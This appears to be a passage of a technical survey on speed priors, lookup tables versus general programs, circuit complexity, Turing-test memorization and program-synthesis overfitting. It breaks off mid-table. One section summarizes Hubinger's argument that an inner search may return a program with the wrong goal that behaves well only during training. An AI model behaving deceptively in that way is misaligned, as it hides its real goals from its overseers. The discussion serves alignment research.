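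Filan and colleagues showed that approximating Schmidhuber's version takes at most exponential time in the length of the sequence, while their method for $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. The difference comes from how much long programs could still add. After $k$ phases, the programs that have not yet contributed can add at most $2^{-k}$ to Schmidhuber's prior. For $S_{Kt}$, programs longer than $k$ bits could still add as much as $1/(k+1)$ together, because the only limit on them is that each needs at least $k+1$ steps to read its own code.

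Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a program could use it to generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, as in Legg's proof. But this sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, and the predictor makes only logarithmically many errors on such sequences.

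## Heavier charges for running time

Levin cost adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, so a table's speed rarely makes up for its length. Suppose the search instead adds $c$ bits for every step. A program of $l$ bits that takes $t$ steps then has cost $l + ct$, and the program the search selects depends on which steps count towards $t$.

### Total time and the slowest question

In the running example, the memorizing program has $n + 1{,}000$ bits and takes 5 steps per question, while the general program has 10,000 bits and takes 50. If $t$ is the total time over all $n$ questions, the memorizing program costs less when

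$$n + 1{,}000 + 5cn < 10{,}000 + 50cn,$$

which means $n(1 - 45c) < 9{,}000$. For $c = 0.02$ the bracket is 0.1, so the break-even size rises from 9,000 questions to 90,000. For $c = 1/45$, or about 0.022, the bracket is zero and the memorizing program costs less on a test of any size. Each extra question still lengthens it by one bit, but now adds at least one bit more in time charges to the general program.

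A longer test therefore helps the general program only if storing an answer takes more bits than $c$ times the number of steps a lookup saves. With 1,024 equally common answers, each answer takes 10 bits to store, and the table beats the general program at every size only if $c$ is at least 0.22. If 1% of the answers are yes and the rest are no, each answer takes 0.081 bits on average, and the table does so once $c$ reaches 0.0018.

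The outcome is different if $t$ is the time for the slowest single question. The charge is then $5c$ for one program and $50c$ for the other, however long the test is, and the break-even size is $9{,}000 + 45c$:

| Bits per step | Break-even size, total time | Break-even size, slowest question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16,400 | 9,000 |
| 0.02 | 90,000 | 9,001 |
| 1 | none | 9,045 |
| 100 | none | 13,500 |

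Charging for the average time per question gives the same results as the last column, because each program here takes equally long on every question. The two charges give different results when a few questions are hard. If the general program takes 50 steps on average but 5,000 on the hardest question, then at $c = 1$ the break-even size is 9,045 for average time and 13,995 for the slowest question. In both cases, the general program still beats the table if the test is long enough, provided that the added questions are no harder than the earlier ones.

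The choice of computer also matters more than under Levin cost. A machine that needs twice as many steps for everything adds one bit to every program's Levin cost, so the ranking doesn't change. With a charge of $c$ bits per step, the same machine effectively doubles $c$. If the search charges 0.02 bits per step for total time, moving to the slower machine is equivalent to raising the charge to 0.04, and the table then wins at every size.

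A moderate charge can help by eliminating programs that are too slow to use. In the earlier example with 40-bit answers, Levin search ranked a 2,000-bit program that tried all $2^{40}$ candidates ahead of an efficient general program of 10,000 bits. At 0.02 bits per step, the exhaustive program's total is about 22 trillion bits for a single question. The efficient program's total is lower than a table's when there are at least 231 questions.

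The program with the lowest total charge may also store some answers and calculate the rest. Gwern, commenting on Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021), gives the example of chess endgames. Complete endgame databases take up petabytes, while a program that computes them takes up kilobytes. Gwern expects a search that charges for both space and time to choose a program that stores the most frequent endgames, perhaps in a few megabytes, and works out the others when needed. Storing a result lowers the total charge if $c$ times the steps saved per use, multiplied by the number of uses, exceeds the result's length in bits. A program that stores only some results is still general, since it can calculate the others.

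### Unrolled loops and colliding spheres

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that a strong enough bias towards speed produces "a lookup table that memorizes everything". He uses "speed prior" for a family of penalties, including ones that combine program length with the maximum or average number of steps.

The average-time charge needed for the memorizing program to win depends on the test. With 20,000 questions, the memorizing program in the running example is 11,000 bits longer than the general one and saves 45 steps per question, so it wins if the charge is more than 244 bits per step. With 200,000 questions, the threshold is about 4,240 bits per step.

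Hubinger also expects a speed bias to favor unrolled loops, in which a loop is replaced with as many copies of its code as the training examples required. Suppose a program adds two numbers digit by digit, and no number on the test has more than four digits. A version with four copies of the code for one digit doesn't have to check each time whether any digits remain. If unrolling adds 180 bits and saves 8 steps per question, it saves 0.16 bits per question at $c = 0.02$. Under a charge for total time, the unrolled program then has a lower total charge on any test with more than 1,125 questions. Adding more short numbers to the test increases its advantage, but it fails on five-digit numbers, so a single five-digit question would rule it out.

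Hubinger's main example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. In the training data, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. A search for the shortest program should find one that checks every pair of spheres for collisions, since restricting the check would take extra code. If the search favours fast programs instead, it should find one that checks only nearby pairs, and that program will stop working once the spheres mix.

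With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has ten neighbours, only 5,000 of those pairs need checking. Listing them takes about 95,000 bits, at 19 bits per pair. Under Levin cost, checking a hundredth as many pairs saves only 6.6 bits, far less than the list adds. But with a charge for total time of 0.02 bits per check, the list saves 9,890 bits for each moment simulated, so after ten moments it has saved more bits than it adds.

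A better general program would reduce this advantage. It could divide the cube into small cells, keep track of which cell each sphere is in, and compare only spheres in neighbouring cells. It would give correct answers however much the spheres mix. If this took 20,000 steps per moment, the fixed list would need 317 moments to save enough running time to justify including it.

In reply to his own example, Hubinger suggests that a search biased towards small circuits would still find a program that handles collisions at new positions within a region, and that it would learn the whole problem from data with enough long-distance mixing. A few distant collisions would not be enough, because the program could add those pairs to its list at 19 bits each. He also points out that nobody can run a search for the shortest program, so the fair comparison is with other practical methods.

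A speed bias also hurts more for some subjects than for others. Quantum mechanics is very slow to simulate, but its basic equations fit on a page. Hubinger sees no evidence that nature uses the known shortcuts for approximating them, so he expects a preference for short programs to predict fundamental physics better than a speed bias would. Brains, by contrast, have a lot of memory and are slow at calculations with many sequential steps. He suggests a speed bias may work well for brains and other things that evolved to save energy.

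### Fast circuits and large tables

A Boolean circuit consists of gates that compute "and", "or" and "not", wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates (some definitions count connections instead), and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If the gates all work in parallel, depth measures how long the circuit takes.

A circuit can look up an answer in a table by comparing the incoming question with all $n$ stored questions at once, then repeatedly combining the results in pairs until one answer is left. The combining takes about $\log_2 n$ levels, or 20 for a million questions, and the comparisons add a few more.

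A reader of Hubinger's post objected that the fastest circuit is not always a table. For example, a circuit can tell whether a number is odd just by passing on the last bit, which takes the same time however many questions the test has. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the right function needs more than about $\log n$ levels, which he considers a mild assumption for realistic tasks. The reader answered that a brain receives sensory data about as fast as it can process them, which would leave little processing for each piece of data.

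The objection also applies to some less trivial functions. A circuit can add two 64-bit numbers in about 15 levels, so a table becomes deeper than the general circuit once the test has a few tens of thousands of questions. Memorizing becomes slower than a circuit of depth $D$ only when the test has more than roughly $2^D$ questions. For a depth of 50, that is about $10^{15}$ questions.

The same reader proposed charging for the length of the wires too. A table with $n$ entries takes up space, and a signal needs time to cross it. In three dimensions, some entries must be at a distance of order $n^{1/3}$. If heat has to escape through the surface, the gates must be more spread out, and the distance grows like $n^{1/2}$. Ignoring constant factors, the table becomes slower than the general circuit at these test sizes:

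| Delay of the general circuit | Wires take no time | Distance grows like $n^{1/3}$ | Distance grows like $n^{1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 8,000 | 400 |
| 50 | $10^{15}$ | 125,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | $10^{301}$ | 1 billion | 1 million |

Hubinger thought this was basically a charge for circuit size. The reader disagreed, because a charge for size favours a circuit with one gate fewer even if it is ten times as deep. A charge for wire delay would usually favour the shallower circuit. It would also favour two small separate circuits over one complicated circuit, since their wires are shorter. The reader expected this to produce better-structured solutions but had not tested it.

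### Circuit size and program length

Fast lookup gives a table no advantage when the penalty is for size. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains in a comment on Carauleanu that circuits have no adaptive computation, so a circuit can't memorize a big table and use only part of it. Every gate counts toward the circuit's size, even if a particular question doesn't need it.

But a charge for circuit size increases with repetition, because a program can run one piece of code a thousand times, while a circuit generally needs a thousand copies. If each step of the exhaustive program for 40-bit answers takes one gate, its circuit has about $10^{15}$ gates. If each stored bit also takes about one gate, a table is smaller than that circuit for up to about 27 trillion questions. Under Levin cost, the exhaustive program scored better than the table from 27 questions on.

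Circuit size also limits description length. A circuit's description lists the type of each gate and the sources of its inputs. With about 1,000 possible sources, identifying one takes about 10 bits, so describing a gate with two inputs takes about 22 bits and describing a circuit of 1,000 gates takes about 22,000. There are at most about $2^{22{,}000}$ such circuits, so the counting bound applies. If the smallest circuit that passes a test has this size, about 1.5 million random questions guarantee an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

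Running time alone sets no such limit. A program can contain any amount of code that it never reads, so infinitely many programs can take the same number of steps. Hubinger concludes that a charge for time must be combined with a separate charge for length, and someone has to choose the balance between them. Circuit size has a built-in balance, but he knows of no particular reason to think it is the right one.

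KT complexity makes the connection between circuit size, length and time precise. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, define it for a string $x$ as

$$KT(x) = \min\,(|d| + t),$$

where $|d|$ is the length of a description $d$ from which a fixed universal machine can determine any single bit of $x$ within $t$ steps. The machine can jump to any part of the description, so $t$ can be much smaller than $|d|$. Levin's measure uses $\log t$ instead of $t$.

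If $x$ is the answer key and bit $i$ is the answer to question $i$, KT complexity adds one bit for each step the program takes on its slowest question. The break-even size in the running example is then 9,045. On a test of 20,000 questions, the memorizing program's total is 21,005 bits, so the general program has a lower total if it answers every question in fewer than 11,005 steps. Allender and colleagues also show that $KT(x)$ is never more than the length of $x$ plus a term of order $\log |x|$, because a program can always store the string itself. A program that needs more than about $n$ steps for its slowest answer therefore can't have the lowest total on a test of $n$ yes/no questions.

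Allender and colleagues proved that a string has low KT complexity exactly when a small circuit can compute its bits, up to a polynomial factor. To turn a circuit into a description, they list its connections and let the machine simulate the gates one by one. In the other direction, they build a circuit that has the description wired in and simulates the machine for $t$ steps. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, KT complexity is at most the square of the circuit size, and circuit size is at most the fourth power of the KT complexity.

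The theorem requires a careful definition of size. A circuit that always outputs 0 needs no connections, but the description of a string of $n$ zeros must specify $n$, which usually takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Allender and van Melkebeek resolve this apparent contradiction in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size* by counting the circuit's inputs as part of its size.

These bounds are too loose to show which program a search would return. For a KT complexity of 20,000, they allow circuit sizes from about 140 to about $10^{17}$, so a charge based on circuit size and one based on KT complexity can rank a table and a general program differently.

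### Does double descent count against speed?

*Musings on the Speed Prior* also uses evidence from trained neural networks. As networks trained on the same data get larger, their error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where they can just fit all the training examples, then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Larger networks need more computation, so Hubinger argues that choosing the fastest network that fits the data would mean choosing one near the peak.

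Another reader replied that these experiments vary the network's width, the number of units in each layer. Networks of the same depth take about the same time, since the units in a layer can work in parallel. Greater width increases the total number of operations, so the argument could still apply to a penalty on circuit size. Hubinger accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a penalty on depth. He cites findings that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, which suggests that a heavy penalty on depth need not hurt performance.

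Even for size, the evidence is indirect. The peak occurs at the smallest size where the training method fits the data, but much smaller networks that the method can't find may fit the data too. With a correct answer key and enough random questions, the counting bound guarantees that the smallest of all passing networks has a low error. Double descent is therefore evidence about the networks that training finds at a given size, and may not show what an exhaustive search for the smallest network would return.

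*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also cautions that it is unclear how well these ideas about speed apply to neural networks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) quotes the double-descent argument but suggests that a moderate speed bias does little harm and leaves time for training on more examples.

### Searches inside the selected program

The program that the search returns may itself contain a search. Suppose each question includes a set of labelled images and asks the program to classify another image. The program has to learn a new rule each time, and one way is to try candidate rules until one fits.

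Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the fastest way to search over algorithms doesn't return the fastest algorithm. The penalty for running time applies to the whole process, including the search, and running the returned algorithm may be only a small part of that process.

For example, suppose a 10-bit rule that takes 1,000 steps and a 20-bit rule that takes 100 steps both fit the labelled images. The inner search tries rules in order of length and spends 1,000 steps on each. Trying all rules of up to 10 bits takes about 2 million steps, while trying all rules of up to 20 bits takes about 2.1 billion. The longer rule saves 900 steps per use, so finding it reduces the total running time only if the program uses it more than 2.3 million times. A bias towards speed in the outer search can therefore produce a bias towards short rules in the inner one. With only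 a few labelled images, the shortest rule that fits may be a shortcut rule.

Hubinger worries that the inner search might return a program that has the wrong goal and behaves well only during training. He takes tasks whose smallest circuits search for a solution and then run it, and combines them into a single task. If the inner search returns a program of this kind on one of the original tasks, the smallest circuit for the combined task does the same. As one reader pointed out, the proof doesn't use any special property of deception, so it would apply equally to shortcut rules.

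Other readers questioned whether the smallest or fastest program would search at all. People use machine learning because they don't know the solution, but a program could already contain it. Such a program could identify the task and run a stored rule, which would save the time needed for search. Hubinger replied that the size of such a table counts toward a circuit's charge, and that even under a pure speed charge, looking up answers can become slower than calculating them if there are enough tasks. His example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where he thinks a table could hardly beat a method that moves downhill step by step.

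Carauleanu similarly argues that a table grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while a learning procedure grows much more slowly. The break-even calculation is the same, with tasks in place of questions, and the result again depends on which steps the search charges for. In the example above, the inner search takes about 2 million steps, which adds 41,000 bits at $c = 0.02$. If the charge is for the slowest question, these bits are added once, and the inner search has a lower total than storing a 10-bit rule for each task after about 4,100 tasks, ignoring the code for either method. If the charge is for total time, 41,000 bits are added for every question, and storing the rules always has the lower total.

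One reader of Carauleanu's post pointed out that a hash table lookup takes about the same number of steps however many entries the table has. Carauleanu replied that the hash values must get longer as the table grows, so the time eventually rises with the logarithm of its size. Christiano added that reading an $n$-bit question and writing an $m$-bit answer takes at least $n + m$ operations. But he basically agreed that a table is always faster than learning if a program can use just the part of the table it needs.

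*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes a related objection for neural networks. Human programmers often write searches because they are short and computing time costs less than the programmer's time. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so a search uses computation that could go towards a better direct method. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. In a comment, a reader expected networks to combine the two methods by learning rules of thumb that make a search much more efficient.

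Carauleanu suggests that a charge for time could also lead training to modify the inner search until it returns rules that run faster. In the example, though, running the 10-bit rule takes only 1,000 of about 2 million steps, so even a rule that took no time would reduce the total by only 0.05%.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* includes a guess that storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out again each time. The post recommends starting training with a small time limit and raising it until the network performs well, on the assumption that training finds the simplest program within each limit. This should exclude programs that waste time working out what they could have stored, but it can also favour programs that store their answers in a table. In the running example, the memorizing program passes the test once the limit reaches 5 steps,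 while the general program needs 50. Adding questions to the test doesn't help until the table no longer fits into the network.

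## What a passed test shows about how the program works

Suppose a search returns a program that passes the test, and we know only its length and its answers. Since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation, philosophers have argued about how much a machine's answers show. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

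### A conversation stored in a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass a conversation test by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each reply from the judge, it repeats the process using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. A smaller version stores a tree with one prepared response to each thing the judge might type at each point.

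The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its responses as well as on its capacity to respond sensibly.

Block considered the objection that the list would be impossibly long. With $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Another objection was that the programmers have to know the length of the test. Block answered that people die, so they can't pass tests of unlimited length either.

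A fixed test is far easier to memorize than a free conversation. If the judge's 50 sentences are fixed in advance, the machine needs only 50 replies. If the judge may type any of the $10^{15}$ sentences at each of the 50 turns, the tree of possible conversations has $10^{750}$ branches.

### How long a table could last

One could amend the definition so that a machine counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosion in size. Block thought this would concede his point, because it sets a condition on the inside of the machine. Shieber replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that the test can check this condition from the outside, given one assumption about physics.

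Suppose the judge runs $k$ separate tests with randomly drawn messages, and the machine responds sensibly in at least three quarters of them. If it could handle at most half of all possible sequences of messages, the chance of this result would be below $e^{-k/16}$. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. After enough tests with this success rate, the judge can be confident that the machine would also respond sensibly to a large share of the messages that nobody typed.

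A table must store replies to all of those messages. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly $2^n$ possible texts of $n$ characters. Shieber estimated that the observable universe can hold at most $10^{200}$ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, so a table as large as the universe would run out of replies after about that many characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold $10^{1000}$ times as much, the table would last about four minutes.

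Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounted for the time signals need to cross the machine. This reduces the longest test the machine could pass from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre could pass only tests shorter than six seconds.

Compression barely changes these results. Reducing storage a thousandfold, for example by using a retrieval structure that leaves out the questions, would add only about ten characters. But a limit on storage does not exclude short rules that produce sensible replies by simple tricks. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block, and left open whether another argument shows that an unintelligent machine could pass.

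### A table made from a working program

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubted that Block's table would be trivial. McDermott counted about $10^{367}$ possible messages even if the judge may type only 500 characters at a time, mostly common words. A tree for 50 exchanges would have more than $10^{17{,}000}$ nodes, so it matters how such a table could come to exist. If a vast crowd of actors thought up the replies in advance, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors, with a delay.

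McDermott's alternative starts with a program that models a person's mind. Compilers often speed up a program by unrolling its loops. If a compiler did this to the whole program, for every message the judge could type in an hour, it would produce an enormous tree of "if" statements equivalent to Block's table. No step changes what the program does within the hour, and McDermott saw no step at which its intelligence would disappear. So if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

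Even if McDermott is right about mental states, only the original program can continue the conversation after the hour. The table has to grow with the length of the conversation, so it is a memorizing program wherever it came from.

McDermott also mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hájek to add a size requirement to the Turing test. A program would have to be reasonably small, which would force it to compress its information about the world.

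### The agent structure problem

AI safety researchers have a similar question about programs that act. An agent, in the everyday sense, steers events towards particular outcomes and does so in many different circumstances. The agent structure problem asks whether a program that behaves like this must also be built like an agent. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, takes that to mean having three parts:

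- a world model, which starts out ignorant and updates on what the program observes
- a planning module, which proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their results
- a representation of the program's goals, which determines which predicted result it prefers

Altair's interest comes from arguments about whether training is likely to produce AI systems with dangerous goals. Many of these arguments rely on informally counting the kinds of program that would do well in training, and a theorem could make the counting precise.

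In Altair's loose formalism, a policy is a program that receives an observation at each step, updates its memory and outputs an action. An environment receives the action, changes its own state and outputs the next observation. Every policy in some large class runs for $t$ steps in every environment in a class of environments. Each policy gets a score based on the states the environments went through, and policies that score below a threshold are eliminated.

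The environments have to vary for this to select agents. If they were all mazes without loops, and the score depended only on reaching the exit, a policy that always followed the left wall would get a perfect score without planning.

A table that lists the next action for every possible sequence of past observations can also get a high score. With two possible observations per step, there are about a billion sequences of 30 observations, each needing its own row. Altair therefore also sets a maximum description length, which excludes large tables. This maximum must be at least the length of an ideal agent, because otherwise it might exclude every policy with a high score.

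Suppose $s(\pi)$ measures how much agent structure a policy $\pi$ has, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. Let $d$ be the gap between the policy's score and the ideal score after $t$ steps, and let $l$ be its length. Altair hopes for a function $g$ such that, for every policy,

$$s(\pi) \ge g(t, d, l),$$

where $g$ approaches 1 as $t$ grows without limit, $d$ shrinks to 0 and $l$ comes down to the length of an ideal agent. Someone who knew the size of a trained model, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate a minimum for its agent structure.

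Altair says this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, including $s$, are undefined. The inequality is trivially true if $g$ is always 0. The limit might also be less than 1, or depend on how the three quantities approach their limits. Altair would be equally excited by a proof that a policy can perform robustly well with no agent structure.

It is hard to say what should count as having a world model. A program could repeatedly pick one possible world that fits its observations and adjust its plan slightly to work better there. It might arrive at the same plan as a program with a separate world model, but its overall beliefs about the world would not be stored anywhere in its memory.

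The limit on length also excludes fewer tables than it seems to. A table needs rows only for the sequences that occur. If nothing is random, 1,000 environments that run for 30 steps produce at most 30,000 different sequences, and a table for those might be short enough to meet the limit. Excluding it would require many more environments, or environments that behave randomly. Altair suggests robustness as another filter. Any finite table lacks rows for some situations, so it may fail in a larger class of environments, where a policy with agent structure may still do well.

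### "Not a table" and "general"

Harwood's lower bound on the size of a lookup table is a modest result of the kind Altair is looking for, and it does have a proof. It combines a fact about the program's structure, its length, with its behaviour on a test, and concludes that the program is not a table. Together with the counting arguments for short programs, it allows these conclusions about a 10,000-bit program that passes a yes/no test with equally many yeses and noes:

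| Questions passed | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 800 | The program isn't a table with a codeword for each question |
| 20,000 | The answers have a pattern, and the program makes use of it |
| 694,000, drawn at random | The program's error is at most 1%, with 99% confidence |

A program that passes a test of 800 questions may still have memorized every answer, since a retrieval structure of the same length as the program can hold about 9,000 answers. A program that passes 20,000 questions can't have memorized them all unless the answers have a pattern, but it could still be a shortcut rule, with or without a list of corrections.

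The last conclusion concerns how often the program is wrong, not how it works. A program that is always right might calculate its answers directly or try every possibility. Harwood's bound doesn't establish which method the program uses, or whether it contains a world model or goals.

### Questions the search has not seen

That last conclusion requires 694,000 questions because the search chose the program from about $2^{10{,}001}$ candidates for its success on those same questions. If the tester draws new questions after the search has finished, only one program could pass by luck. A program with an error rate above 1% answers all 459 new random questions correctly less than 1% of the time. So 459 new questions give the same assurance as 694,000 old ones, and the tester doesn't need to know the program's length.

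Questions written before the search work equally well if they stay secret. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence, but slowly if each one reveals only whether the program passed. About 1,830 secret questions are enough even if someone can submit up to a million programs, one after another, until one passes.

Secret questions convince only people who know they were secret. Shieber points out that a judge can produce a "cooked demo" by keeping to topics the program's makers have prepared for. Its transcript looks the same to an outsider as that of an honest test.

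The program must also run without outside help. In an example from Block, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. His moves are brilliant, even in games he could not have memorized. A short program with an internet connection could forward secret questions to a person or a larger program. Its description length would not include anything the helper knows.

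Fresh questions also test a program only on the range they come from, so a tester who wants to exclude a shortcut rule may have to widen that range, as Altair does by adding environments.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open-ended test with increasingly complex questions, and argues that this protects it against developers who train on the answers. In one part, language models have to write formulas or Python scripts that produce a given sequence of numbers. Scripts that just print the sequence are classed separately as trivial. This distinction works only for sequences that have a pattern, since no program for a random sequence is much shorter than a script that prints it.

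### Forbidding lists in the description

One can also keep the same questions and change how the search measures complexity. José Hernández-Orallo proposed a definition of intelligence based on an "intensional variant of Kolmogorov complexity". In logic, an intensional definition of a set gives a rule for membership instead of listing the members. Intensional complexity is the length of the shortest description in which no part merely lists cases.

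An intensional measure excludes memorizing programs as descriptions, so the search can select the general program even when the test is well below the break-even size.

The measure also rules out a general program with a list of exceptions. If the answer key contains mistakes, there may be no allowed program that matches it perfectly, so the search has to accept some mismatches.

For this to work, the ban has to cover disguised lists of answers. A hash function whose seed is chosen to reproduce the answers has no rows for individual questions, but the seed takes about as many bits as the answers themselves. Even a strict ban allows shortcut rules, because they don't list answers.

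Hernández-Orallo also used Kolmogorov complexity to design an intelligence test, the C-test. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) includes it in a survey of tests and definitions based on such measures. The C-test's exercises resemble the series in IQ tests, but a formal theory guides their selection.

### How much the training tasks leave out

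Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, suggests measuring how much a program would still have to learn after it has solved the training tasks. Let $T$ be the shortest program that does perfectly on the training tasks, and let $S$ be the shortest one that does well enough on the later evaluation tasks. The generalization difficulty is

$$GD = \frac{K(S|T)}{K(S)}.$$

Since $K(S|T)$ is the complexity of $S$ given $T$, the generalization difficulty is the share of the full solution that is missing from the training solution. It is 0 if the training solution already does well enough on the evaluation tasks, and close to 1 if the training solution doesn't help in writing the full one.

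Suppose the task is to recognize leap years, and the training tasks cover the years from 1901 to 2099. These two Python expressions can stand in for $T$ and $S$:

```
y%4<1
y%[4,16][y%25<1]<1
```

The first is the shortcut rule "divisible by 4", which passes all the training tasks. The second checks for divisibility by 16 if the year is a multiple of 25 and by 4 otherwise, which is right for every year. It has 18 characters, 13 of which are missing from the first expression, so the generalization difficulty is about 13/18, or 0.72. This is a rough estimate because it counts characters instead of using Kolmogorov complexity and ignores the information about where to insert the missing characters.

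Adding the year 1900 to the training tasks rules out the first expression but doesn't make the task easier to generalize from. The 12-character expression `y%4<1<y-1899`, which means "divisible by 4 and later than 1900", now passes, and its extra characters don't help in writing the full rule. The difficulty falls to zero only when the training years are varied enough that the full rule is the shortest expression that fits them.

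In Chollet's example, the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is $x > 0$. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one is correct. Chollet concludes that a system that always returns the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty.

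That doesn't contradict the guarantee for the shortest program that passes a long test, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also states. The guarantee applies to new questions from the same source as the test, while Chollet is concerned with situations that differ from those in training. The example also doesn't show that storing points is generally better. If the label of −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the program with the stored points would have been wrong.

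A passed test can also reflect what the search started with. Chollet therefore defines a second version of the measure, in which the program that produces $S$ may use the initial search system as well as $T$. If the system's programming language already has an instruction that performs much of the task, like the built-in loop in the 2026 reproduction of Schmidhuber's counting experiment, that program has to supply less of the solution.

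Chollet's measure of intelligence is roughly the skill a system reaches, multiplied by this second kind of difficulty and divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. The measure applies to the system that produces programs. Chollet regards the programs themselves as having skill but not intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is.

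## Program synthesis and repair against fixed test suites

Several kinds of existing systems search for code that passes given tests. Synthesis tools build small programs from examples or a logical specification. Repair tools edit a faulty program until it passes. Coding models write whole programs and revise them based on the test results. Only some of these systems prefer short programs, so some are more relevant to the theory than others.

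### Synthesis from examples

Suppose a tool has to find a function of two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, from three examples: (1, 0) gives 1, (0, 2) gives 2, and (1, 2) gives 2. If the tool's language has conditions, one solution is always available:

```
if x=1 and y=0 then 1
else if x=0 and y=2 then 2
else if x=1 and y=2 then 2
else 0
```

This nested if-statement is a lookup table with one branch per example. If each number, variable, operator and "if" counts as one symbol, every example adds nine symbols. The intended function returns the larger of the two numbers and can be written in six symbols as `if x<=y then y else x`. A search that tries the smallest expressions first will stop at six symbols or fewer and never reach the table. It may still return the wrong function. For example, `if 1<=y then y else 1` also has six symbols and fits all three examples, but it gives 1 instead of 2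 for (2, 0).

*Scaling Enumerative Program Synthesis via Divide and Conquer* (Alur, Radhakrishna and Udupa, 2017) describes how a search that tries smaller expressions first can reject wrong candidates by using a checker that compares each one with a full specification. The search starts without examples and tries 0, the smallest expression. The checker returns the input (1, 0), for which 0 is wrong. The search then tries 1, which fails on (0, 2), and later $x+y$, which fails on (1, 2). Each failure becomes a new example, and after hundreds of expressions the search finds the correct one. If the language contains a correct expression, this method always returns the smallest one.

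With a fixed test, no checker verifies the program that the search returns. If the test consisted only of (1, 0) and (0, 2), the search would return $x+y$ and stop. *Maniposynth* (2022) gives a well-known example of a synthesizer following such a shortcut rule, in which it continues a list of months as "January, Febuary, Maruary". The rule adds "uary" to the first three letters of each month, which is short and gives the correct answer for January.

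Smallest-first search also becomes exponentially slower as the solution gets longer. Alur and colleagues' tool, EUSolver, searches separately for possible answers, such as $x$ and $y$, and for conditions, such as $x \le y$, then joins them into a decision tree. To build a program that returns the larger of two numbers, it needs only 4 answers and 11 conditions. In a 2016 competition with 852 tasks specified by examples, EUSolver solved 787, while a solver that searched strictly by size solved one. But a task counted as solved if the program matched its examples, so these figures don't measure how many of the programs were general.

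EUSolver gives up the guarantee of the smallest solution. In one task, the answer is 1 if $x+y \le 2$ and 0 otherwise, for nonnegative $x$ and $y$. EUSolver first found a program with separate cases for $x=0$, $x=1$ and $x=2$, and found the condition $x+y \le 2$ only when it kept searching. In *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (2021), Ji and Xia proved that EUSolver doesn't meet Occam learning's requirement that the program's length grow more slowly than the number of examples. A table with one branch per example violates this requirement. Their tool, PolyGen, meets it and generalized significantly better than EUSolver in their experiments.

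Other tools limit the number of branches directly. *Synthesis of Data Completion Scripts using Finite Tree Automata* (2017) first looks for a one-branch program that fits all the examples, then adds branches one at a time until it finds a fit. It can return a branch for every example only if nothing with fewer branches fits. *SynGuar* (2021) also addresses shortcut rules, by applying a counting bound in practice. It counts the candidate programs during the search and uses that count to calculate how many examples a guarantee requires.

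### Why a richer language makes overfitting worse

A language with more operations can express more correct programs, but also more wrong ones that fit the examples. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Overfitting in Synthesis* by running five synthesis tools on 180 tasks, each in six increasingly rich languages. The tools had to find loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop and help prove the program correct. A checker supplied a counterexample for every wrong proposal.

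All five tools failed on some tasks that they could solve in a less expressive language. When the language gained multiplication by a constant, for instance, CVC4 could no longer solve 21 tasks within the 30-minute limit. To find out why, Padhi and colleagues counted how many programs their own tool, LoopInvGen, proposed before it succeeded. In 65% of the comparisons between two languages, LoopInvGen was slower with the more expressive one. In 67% of these slowdowns the number of proposals stayed the same, so the main cause was the larger number of programs to search. In 27% of them the tool needed more proposals, because it had picked more wrong programs that fit the examples so far.

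One task, from the 2018 synthesis competition, shows the pattern:

| What the language adds | Proposals | Time |
|---|---|---|
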